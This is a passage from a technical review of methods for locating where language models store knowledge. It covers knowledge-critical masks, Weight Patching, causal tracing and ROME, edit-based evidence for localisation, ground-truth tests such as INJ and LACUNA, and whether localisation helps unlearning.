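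The targets were groups of 11 to 40 simple relations, such as "A house is a building." For GPT-2 small and targets from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, the average perplexities were:

| Intervention | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Remove a learned 1.4% of weights | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Remove a random 1.4% of weights | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
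| Remove a learned 4.7% as whole neurons | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

The learned mask damaged the target facts far more than the random one did, and damaged everything else less. Masks made of whole neurons were less precise, which suggests that a single neuron is often used for several facts. The learned masks still cover many weights. Bayazit and colleagues masked only the upper half of the layers, where 1.4% is about 600,000 weights, for between 11 and 19 facts.

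The mask had a much weaker effect on rewordings than on the original sentences. Across 20 other wordings, it raised GPT-2 small's perplexity on the targets by roughly a fifth from an average of 3,231, while perplexity on the original wordings more than quadrupled. The absolute increases, 492 to 916, were similar to the result in the table. The model already predicted the targets poorly in these other wordings, which left little for the mask to suppress.

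In a more demanding test, Bayazit and colleagues removed the region for facts relevant to a set of multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned the damaged model to answer them. When they trained only the output layer, accuracy on the relevant questions was 14.4 points below that of an undamaged model, compared with 3.2 points for a random mask. When they trained all the weights, the gap for the relevant region was only 3.6 points. This training either taught the model the facts again or gave it another way to access what was left of them.

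The masks also show that such a region isn't unique. When the search was repeated for the same facts with a different random seed, the weights shared by the two regions made up only 3–4% of their combined total. That is several times the overlap expected by chance, but over 90% of the weights in each region were still different. Removing only the few weights common to all three seeds raised perplexity on the targets by just 7.9. Removing all three regions together raised it by 1,984, about five times as much as removing one. The facts therefore depended on many weights, and removing quite different sets of weights could disrupt them.

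This also makes the random control less decisive. It shows that an arbitrary 1.4% of weights wouldn't work, but the learned mask was adjusted thousands of times toward the target. A fairer comparison would exclude the first region and run the same search on the remaining weights. Because the regions overlap so little, that search would probably succeed too.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that zeroing as few as five attention heads could cut performance on a chosen ability by up to 60%, while largely sparing unrelated tasks. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for heads whose removal improves performance. Removing at most three heads raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions they hadn't used to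 choose the heads. The model must have already had the knowledge needed for those extra answers, and the removed heads must have interfered with its use. A drop in performance doesn't prove that the removed heads stored the missing knowledge, because a head may be needed to produce an answer without storing any of it.

### Swapping weights between paired models

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the distinction between holding information and passing it on. The method compares a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. It copies the fine-tuned weights of a single component, either an attention head or an MLP neuron, into the base model and runs both models on the same prompt. Like grafting, this tests whether copying a region transfers an ability.

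Suppose fine-tuning made one neuron send a signal when a prompt asks for capital letters, and an unchanged head copies this signal to the end of the prompt. Pasting the head's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model adds the signal, because the activation already contains it. Swapping in the head's weights has no effect, because the base model has no signal to copy. Swapping in the neuron's weights produces the signal, which the base model's own head then copies. But if fine-tuning had changed both components in ways that depend on each other, swapping either one alone might have no effect, and the method would miss both.

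Long answers are hard to compare word by word, so Sun, Zhang and colleagues measured a model's internal state instead. They averaged the difference between activations with and without the instruction to get a direction for that instruction. F is the similarity between the model's activation and this direction at one chosen layer. The score of a component c is

E(c) = [F(base with c's fine-tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

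averaged over prompts. If F is 0.2 for the base model, 0.8 for the fine-tuned model and 0.35 after the swap, the component has restored a quarter of the difference.

On prompts that require an answer in capital letters, pasting activations identified mainly heads in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, while swapping weights identified neurons in the early layers. Zeroing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model helped little. Zeroing the early neurons hurt performance, and restoring them improved it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neurons are likely sources of the ability and that the heads collect and route the neurons' output. The heads also attended much more to the words of the instruction than random heads did.

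As a further check, they traced back from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them. Averaged over six kinds of instruction, 54–57% of the neurons for the best-matching head were also on the list from swapping weights, and 34–37% across all 20 heads. Some of this agreement may be built in, because tracing scores neurons by multiplying weight changes by gradients, and so does the shortcut that screens neurons for swapping:

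F(after the swap) − F(base) ≈ Σ Δθ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p

The sum runs over the component's weights, and Δθ_p is the change that fine-tuning made to each. For the 3-billion-parameter model, testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours, while the approximation took six seconds. The approximation found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model but only 49% in one with 13 billion parameters, so the neurons it identifies still have to be confirmed with exact swaps.

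The contrast between neurons and heads may also reflect what the experiment swapped. Sun, Zhang and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads can share the same keys and values. A head that had learned something in its value matrix could therefore appear only to route information. The researchers also studied only six of the benchmark's instruction types, those for which they could find a reliable direction.

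Even with these limits, Weight Patching can show whether a component's own weights contribute to the difference between two models, which pasting activations can't. If both models learned a fact in pre-training, there may be no difference to find, so the method is little help in locating that fact.

### Controls and permissible conclusions

| Method | Quantity measured | Control used | Permissible conclusion |
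|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | Effect of a very small change to a parameter | Random regions, in the grafting tests | A small change here would affect the answer |
| Knowledge neurons | Probability lost as one neuron's activation falls to zero | Highly active neurons; random neurons for edits | These neurons contribute to the answer on these prompts |
| Grafting | Performance after copying a region's fine-tuned weights | Random regions and those with the largest gradients | This region is enough for the task, though others may be too |
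| Knowledge-critical subnetworks | Perplexity after removing a region | Random masks of equal size | The answers depend on this region, and may depend equally on others |
| Weight Patching | How far one component's fine-tuned weights restore an internal state | Random components; pasted activations | Fine-tuning changed this component in a way that helps produce the behaviour |

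## Whether a successful edit shows where the knowledge was

Researchers often test whether they have found where a model stores a fact by editing that place, and they count a successful edit as confirmation. The test is informative only if the same edit would have failed elsewhere. Two groups have tried editing elsewhere, one with facts and one with truthfulness, and both found that the edits often worked there too.

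### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced causal tracing together with the editor ROME. Tracing, as the first section described, hides the subject of a prompt and measures how far restoring one clean activation recovers the answer. To hide "Paris" in "Paris is in", it adds random noise to the word's embeddings. After the restoration, the later layers continue from the clean value. The tracing effect is

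effect = P(France | noised Paris, one clean state) − P(France | noised Paris)

Hase and colleagues divide this increase in probability by the drop that the noise caused, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In one of their examples, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 before the noise and 0.001 after it. A restoration that brought the probability back to 0.37 would have an effect of 0.4.

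Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. One layer's MLP output is too small to recover much alone, so the MLP and attention tests restore about ten neighbouring layers together and can only narrow the location to a band of layers.

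### How ROME writes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key, k\*, is the neurons' activity at the last token of "Paris", averaged over several texts that end with the name. The value, v\*, is an output for that layer that makes the model answer "Italy". ROME finds v\* by gradient descent, with a KL penalty that discourages changes to how the model continues "Paris is a". It then replaces W with

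Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and reduces the update's effect on activity that many subjects share. Multiplying both sides by k\* gives Ŵk\* = v\*, so the layer now returns the new value for Paris.

This formula can insert the new fact whether or not the layer held the old one. Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, Paris activates only the first neuron, and an output of 5 makes the model answer "Italy". Let C be the identity matrix. If W is (0, 1), the layer contributes nothing for Paris and the update is (5, 0). If W is (3, 1), the layer already contributes 3 and the update is (2, 0). In both cases, the output for Paris becomes 5, and a city that activates only the second neuron still gets 1. The search for v\* runs the rest of the model, so it can find a value strong enough to outweigh a fact held in other layers.

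"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" nevertheless used ROME to confirm what tracing had found. It tested edits at different combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits at the last token of the subject worked best, and their effect on rewordings peaked at layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. The paper took this as evidence of where the model stores facts, but it also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that layer 18 can hold the fact, but training may have stored it in another layer, such as layer 14. The comparison also used averages over many facts, so it can't show whether tracing picks the best layer for a particular fact.

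### Comparing tracing and editing one fact at a time

Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly through the model's 28 MLP layers, then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 where ROME and MEMIT normally edit this model.

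The average rewrite score (the measure of edit success from the first section) was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to do very slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor could predict. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

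The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of it probably comes from the last layer. ROME changes what an MLP writes at the subject's last token, and attention in a later layer has to carry that change to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer's MLP, so an edit there can barely affect the answer. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report are about what one would expect if rewrite scores were near 0 at the last layer and near 1 elsewhere. The choice of layer therefore mattered mainly because edits at one of the nine layers barely worked.

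The high scores also leave little variation for tracing to predict, which could hide a real relationship. Other measures with more room to vary gave a similar result. For paraphrases, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's scores, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE questions, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

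Edits might succeed at any layer because every layer holds a little of each fact. Hase and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. Ceiling effects and thinly spread facts may each explain some of the missing correlation. Even so, if edits succeed at nearly every layer, success at one of them doesn't show which layer held the fact.

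### Four other editing problems

Inserting a false answer might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems. They tested each with four methods (ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five). The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, taking the highest value among the four methods.

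| Problem | Goal of the edit for "Paris is in" | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Answer "Italy" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gave when noise hid "Paris" | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "France" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "France" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "France" even when noise hides "Paris" | 3.2 points |

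Fact forcing is the editing task most similar to tracing, since the goal in both is to recover the right answer from a noised subject. Even for fact forcing, a user would get better results by ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer.

Erasure seems the most likely kind of edit to depend on where a fact is stored, but Hase and colleagues conclude that knowing the location doesn't help with it. Their test is narrower than this conclusion, because any edit that makes "France" less likely counts as a success, even one that adds a signal against "France" in a layer that never stored the fact. The unlearning tests in the next section address whether localisation helps to remove information rather than just suppress it.

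### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere, as the edit to component B did in the toy model. They admit that ROME's success across a wide range of layers is a difficulty for this explanation, because swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. The other explanation is that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions, namely which activations carry the fact during a run and where a change to the weights can best alter the answer.

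Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an override can work inside one MLP. The MLP's second matrix maps many neurons to a shorter output. In GPT-2 small it maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so neuron activity can vary in at least 2,304 directions without changing the output. Activity in those directions may still differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, because the MLP's input differs. ROME can connect this unused activity to a new output. In the two-neuron example, where W = (0, 1), the edit raised the weight on the neuron that responded to Paris from 0 to 5.

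To test this in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated each ROME edit by changing activations along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the approximation behaved much like the edit. When they removed the part of that direction that the original matrix maps to zero, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. They also changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome by copying one direction of MLP activity from a prompt about the Colosseum. Copying the MLP's entire activity, which included everything that layer computed about the Colosseum, had a negligible effect, so the layer evidently wasn't supplying the city in normal use.

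Makelov and colleagues see nothing wrong with such an edit, since an editor is supposed to change the model. But they think it is an illusion to infer from ROME's success that the edited layer stored the fact. They expect such edits to be possible in most MLP layers between the parts of a model that exchange a piece of information. On another task, they found a direction that changed the model's behaviour even after they replaced an MLP's weights with random numbers.

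An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* fits the override reading. The paper converts GPT-2 XL's residual stream into word scores after each layer to show when an answer first appears. For "Elon Musk was born in", a word related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the false answer "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the old fact where it was stored, one might expect the new answer to appear at about the same depth as the old one. But this is only one fact, and the new answer could also have appeared early because ROME wrote it very strongly.

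### Truthfulness in randomly chosen attention heads

The layers in the 2023 experiment weren't random controls, and ROME may not make the best possible edit at each of them. Wang and Veitch addressed both points in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They tried to make Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, more truthful on questions that invite common misconceptions.

Wang and Veitch began with an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true from false answers, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. While the model writes, the method adds a vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. Wang and Veitch compared editing these heads with editing 16 random sets of equal size. They scored answers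 by truthfulness multiplied by informativeness so that a model couldn't do well by saying nothing. Editing the selected heads produced clearly higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

This result is weaker evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness than it looks, because the method selects heads and builds its edits from the same activations. Where a head's classifier is inaccurate, the difference between its activations for true and false answers is a noisy direction, which makes for a poor edit. Editing random heads may have worked less well because those edits were worse.

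Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They trained on pairs of answers, one true (y⁺) and one false (y⁻), to minimise

( log [ (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) / (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] − 1/(2τ) )²

Here π₀ is the original model's probability for an answer and π the edited model's. The edit has to make the true answer gain on the false one by a set amount, which τ determines. With τ = 0.5, for example, the ratio in square brackets should reach about 2.7. The edit itself adds to the residual stream

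⟨a, o⟩ Σ W_h b_h

where o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, W_h is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h, and a and b are learned. Setting b_h to zero for every head outside the chosen set confines the edit to that set.

With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training the output matrices for all 1,024 heads. The random sets often did too, including sets that had failed with the simpler method. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched training on all heads, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If the sample is representative, editing any one of roughly 200 of the model's heads would match training on all of them.

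A single-head edit writes through one head but can respond to all 32 heads in its layer, because the procedure restricts b, which determines what the edit writes, but not a, which determines when and how strongly it acts. This may help explain why edits through so many heads worked, and restricting a in the same way would show how much this matters. Location still made some difference, since edits through 19 of the 24 heads did worse than an edit trained on all the heads.

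### Why the best edit is the right comparison

A successful edit is evidence that a place stores a fact only if edits succeed less often in places that don't store it. Suppose that edits succeed in 99% of the places that store a fact and in 96% of the places that don't. A success then raises the odds that the place stores the fact by only about 3%. To estimate the second figure, researchers have to make good edits in places that probably don't store the fact. If a poorly made edit fails in a random region, that doesn't show that a better one would fail there too.

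A fair test compares the best result in the suspected region with the best results in random regions of the same size, after an equally thorough search of each. If the suspected region gives a better result, it has something the others lack, but if the results are equal, the successful edit is no evidence that the knowledge was stored there.

However, equal results don't show that the behaviour has no location. In the toy model, the best edits to A and B are equally good, but only A supplied the original answer. Wang and Veitch say they see no useful sense of localisation in which the location is only as good as a random alternative. That is reasonable for someone who wants to control or monitor the model. But A and B still differ in whether the model relied on them before the edit, and an experiment that only compares places to intervene can't reveal that difference.

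This matters for hyper-networks because training makes them better at finding edits that work. A more capable editor can succeed in more places, so each success is weaker evidence of where the original model stored the knowledge.

The same ability makes hyper-networks useful for running the fair comparison, provided that each region gets its own editor, because an editor trained on the whole model would never have learned to use a random region alone. The editors also need equal training and the same limit on how much they change other answers. HiEdit's random controls come close to this design, and most of the advantage of its learned selection appeared in measures other than edit success.

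### How far these results reach

Hase and colleagues used short English prompts about simple relations and models of at most 6 billion parameters. They warn that larger models and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. At least the ease of editing isn't limited to older models, as Yang, Tang and colleagues showed by editing Llama 3 8B.

Tracing may also be too noisy to predict much about a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, it placed the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Unreliable measurements weaken any correlation, so the near-zero correlations of 2023 show that the location given by tracing is a poor guide to editing, but a fact's true location could still matter.

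Truthfulness is a broader target than a single fact. A model can become more truthful by growing more cautious or by interpreting questions differently, and many heads might be able to cause such a shift. This doesn't imply that as many heads could change the country the model assigns to Paris without also changing the one it assigns to Marseille. Wang and Veitch argue that their example undermines edit-based evidence for any behaviour, because it shows that a strong result can be misleading. They are right to warn of this, but their example doesn't show how often such evidence misleads for single facts. Finding that out would require running the same experiment on facts.

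By contrast, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with higher tracing effects. For instance, in the part of the model that processes sound, tracing effects were higher and edits worked better at the first word of the subject than at the last. But like ROME's original comparison, this one covers a few configurations and averages over many facts.

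Researchers disagree about whether to use tracing to decide where to edit. *Through the Looking Glass* considers it a compute-heavy step that the 2023 result makes hard to justify. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses it to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B for editing. Hase and colleagues themselves don't dismiss tracing. It drew attention to MLP activity at the last token of a subject's name, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Tracing measures how information moves through a model during a run, and it remains useful for describing that.

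### A comparison in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, seem at first to contradict the 2023 result. Masked diffusion models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream, alongside the ordinary models LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. In all four, tracing identified MLPs in the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token.

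For LLaDA and Dream, they compared tracing with two other ways of locating facts at that token. Gradient attribution multiplies each MLP output by its gradient, and knockout sets the MLP outputs to zero in ten layers at a time. They also ran an editing sweep, applying an adapted version of MEMIT to every run of four neighbouring layers. The table gives each method's rank correlation with tracing across layers, which is 1 if both put the layers in the same order.

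| Model | Gradient attribution | Knockout | Editing sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Dream | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Tracing, attribution and knockout agree on the location, which suggests that it isn't an artefact of adding noise to the subject. All three measure how much an MLP's output matters to the answer in the unedited model, so we would expect them to agree. None of them shows which weights training changed to store the fact.

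LLaDA's 0.98 for the editing sweep is the surprising figure, since Hase and colleagues found almost no relationship between tracing and editing. But Park and Jo compared average patterns across layers, and even used different facts for the tracing and the editing. Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Both results can hold at once, as these invented numbers show:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
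|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Tracing effect, fact 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Edit success, both facts | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Average tracing effect and edit success rank the layers in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But in the early layer, edits work equally well for both facts, even though their tracing effects are 0.7 and 0.1. For fact 2, someone relying on tracing would edit the middle layer, but editing the early layer works better. Tracing could therefore help someone choose one layer for all edits without helping them choose a layer for each fact.

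The rank correlation of 0.98 is also easier to reach than it sounds. Both curves are smooth because neighbouring positions in the sweep share three of their four layers, and two smooth curves that decline with depth will have a high rank correlation whatever causes the decline.

In Dream, even the average results of tracing and editing did not match. Tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers, while edits kept working across a much broader range, as one would expect if edits can override a fact from many places. A smaller diffusion model, DiffuGPT, showed a similar mismatch across tokens, with tracing effects strongest at the first token of the subject and edits most successful at the last. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers to edit in each model by measuring edit success directly. Tracing and editing the same individual facts in LLaDA would show whether the close agreement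 between the two methods there holds fact by fact, which is where the relationship disappeared in GPT-J.

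## Tests on models whose storage location is known

Tracing, gradient attribution and knockout agreed for LLaDA and Dream, but they could share a mistake. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* that checking attribution methods against each other is circular. If we treat the parameters that one method picks out as the true location and grade a second method against them, the grade measures only how far the two methods agree. In the first section's toy example, an attention head copied the country from "Paris" to the end of the sentence without storing anything about Paris. Every method that measures a component's importance during a run would rate that head highly, so using more of these methods would only increase our confidence in the wrong answer.

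A ground-truth mask specifies which parameters can store a piece of information, and the experimenter sets it before the model learns that information. The experimenter can then check a localisation method against the mask, which avoids the circularity of checking it against another localisation method.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

In a test called INJ, Chang and colleagues trained a separate copy of a language model on each of the 156 sentences described in the first section. Training could change only the W₂ columns of a random 1% of the MLP neurons. A localisation method then selected 1% of the neurons in each layer and was scored by recall, the share of the trained neurons that it found.

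The tests compared five methods. "Activations" ranks neurons by how active they are, multiplied by the length of their columns. Integrated gradients is the method behind knowledge neurons. "Zero-out" switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from research on shrinking networks, learn a mask that keeps the loss on the sentence low with as few neurons as possible. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, since each neuron must eventually be kept or removed.

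| Recall, in per cent | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zero-out | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All five methods beat random choice, the learned masks by a wide margin. Each method selected as many neurons as training had changed, so the share of trained neurons it found equals the share of its selections that were correct. But in Pythia 6.9B, about 63% of the neurons that Hard Concrete selected had not changed. When it selected five times as many, it found 76.4% of the trained neurons, but only about 15% of its selections were correct.

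Some of the misses may not be real errors. The ground-truth mask marks every column that training could change, but training may have left some of them almost unchanged. Leaving out such a column is correct, yet it counts as a miss. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a tenth as many neurons, so that the model would be more likely to need all of them. Hard Concrete's recall in GPT-2 XL rose from 29.7% to 47.5%, even though the target was now only 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select only that many.

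### Removing the neurons that a method names

Text memorised in ordinary training has no ground-truth mask, so Chang and colleagues devised a second test, DEL, which switches off the neurons that a method identifies and measures how much of the text the model can still reproduce. They collected 505 memorised passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including Churchill quotations, the signs of the zodiac and the MIT License. They preferred switching neurons off to editing them because it gives much less freedom to change the model's behaviour, and an edit can succeed at a location that never stored the text, as the previous section showed.

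The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. Accuracy is the share of a passage's remaining tokens that the model predicts correctly, and it was close to 100% before the neurons were removed.

| Method | GPT-2 XL: target passage | Other passages | Pythia 6.9B: target passage | Other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
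| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-out | −46.1 | −4.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random choice | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Integrated gradients did the least damage to other passages, but it also erased less of the target, so it is fairer to compare the methods at similar levels of forgetting. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 0.1% of the neurons with Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the other passages. Integrated gradients had to remove five times as many neurons for similar drops of 32.3 and 4.9 points. The learned mask was therefore no less selective than integrated gradients.

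The damage to other passages was uneven. Removing the neurons for one postal address also harmed recall of other addresses, and there was similar confusion between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either Hard Concrete failed to separate related passages or the model used the same neurons for all of them, and DEL can't distinguish between these explanations.

INJ and DEL ranked the five methods in much the same order. This agreement is more informative than agreement between two attribution methods, because INJ tests against a known storage location. It suggests that methods that erase more text by removing neurons are also better at finding where training stored it. But the comparison covers only five methods, and it doesn't measure what share of the neurons identified for a Churchill quotation actually store the quotation.

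### Unlearning in the true region and in a random one

Even knowing exactly where a model stores information might not help remove it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, using 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of the answers and keep the rest.

Their first experiment used three existing localisation methods, each of which chose the 10% of MLP columns that seemed most relevant to the unwanted answers. Unlearning confined to a random 10% gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than unlearning in any of the chosen regions, in both models. That could simply mean that the localisation methods were poor, so Lee and colleagues removed this possibility by planting the answers themselves:

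1. They trained all of a model's weights on the answers it was meant to keep. The result was a reference model that had never seen the unwanted answers.
2. They chose a random 10% of the MLP columns and trained only those on the unwanted answers.
3. They unlearned the answers twice, once by changing only the columns from the second step and once by changing only a different random 10%.

To score the results, they mixed each unlearned model with the model before unlearning, in steps of 5%, and plotted retention against forgetting for every mixture. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off. They also compared how much the models had forgotten when their general usefulness had dropped to 95% of its starting value.

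Knowing the true region made no detectable difference. Four unlearning procedures, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. The true region did better in nine and the random region in seven, and none of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five repetitions per setting are too few to rule out a small advantage. But the average difference in area was never more than 0.018, while the area for Llama ranged from about 0.50 to 0.62 depending on the unlearning procedure.

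The unlearning procedures adjust weights according to the model's final answers, which may have been too indirect to benefit from the right location. Lee and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the weights until every MLP's output matched the reference model's. The random region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true one. This makes sense because an MLP's output is a sum over its columns, so if planting added something through one set of columns, adjusting another set can cancel it.

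The result might be different for knowledge that occupies far fewer columns. A random 10% of all MLP columns is a large region, and in the vision experiment a learned mask had an advantage only when the masks were small. Lee and colleagues chose 10% because a model could learn the answers about as well by training only those columns as by training all its weights. Also, the scores measure the models' answers straight after unlearning, and a model in which one set of columns cancels another still contains the planted information.

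### Fixing the location with gradient masks

Freezing most of a model is a practical way to plant one sentence. It's less suitable when the model has to keep learning from ordinary text at the same time, because that text should be able to change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, solved this by giving each piece of training text its own mask. The whole network takes part in the prediction, and the mask applies only when the error flows back. They placed the mask on gradients passing through activations. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, placed it on the gradients of the weights themselves, so that with plain gradient descent the update becomes

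Δθ = −ε (m ⊙ ∇L)

where ε is the step size and m is 1 for weights that the text may change and 0 for all others.

This guarantees which weights a text can change directly, but related text may still teach other weights the same thing. To measure such leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, so that it could change any weight. After training, they zeroed the reserved region. From 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the rest of the model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. The model had evidently stored most of what it learned from the unlabelled text in the reserved region. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale. When they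 routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, that coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether zeroing a region erased knowledge or only hid it. They confined biology to a small region of a model trained on Wikipedia, zeroed that region, and then trained the model on biology again. It took 350 steps to recover, the same number as a model trained without data on biology and neighbouring subjects. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU, a standard method, took only 50. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses the same masks to move hazardous knowledge into experts, which are separate MLPs that a developer can delete.

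Even when training confines knowledge to one region, the rest of the model can come to depend on that region. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) used gradient masks to send repeated stories to one set of neurons and all other stories to another. As training went on, removing the first set did more harm to performance on new stories, even though those neurons had never trained on the other stories. This happened because the second set had learned to work alongside the first. Shilov and colleagues reduced this problem by switching off the reserved region whenever the model processed text labelled as unrelated, which trained the rest of the model to work without that region.

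### Writing personal data into known weights

LACUNA is the most detailed test of this kind so far. Boglioni and colleagues continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text and 3.4 billion tokens of material about 1,200 invented people. Questions and answers made up 2 billion tokens of the personal material. The researchers concentrated on four details: email address, phone number, driver's licence number and city of birth.

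They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a non-overlapping mask containing 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually at random. The embeddings, the normalisation parameters and the last two layers were not eligible. Text about a person could change only the weights in the mask for that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. Three of the groups were to be forgotten and three kept, so the unwanted details lay in 15% of the eligible weights and the details to be preserved in a different 15%.

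Masks of 1% or 2% were too small for either model to memorise the details reliably. At 5%, the models memorised fewer details than with unrestricted training, but enough for the tests. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A classifier meant to identify the masked weights did little better than guessing, so unlearning methods could not find the mask just by looking for unusual weights.

After planting the details, Boglioni and colleagues trained adapters in the last two layers to teach the models to answer questions about people. For each type of detail, they then selected 100 people to forget and 100 to keep, all of whose details the model could reproduce.

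### Measuring how well the changes match the mask

*LACUNA* measures localisation precision by treating an unlearning method as a detector of weights inside the forget mask. Each weight gets a score, for example the size of its change during unlearning, and *LACUNA* computes the ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) from these scores. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the mask scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside it, with ties counting as half.

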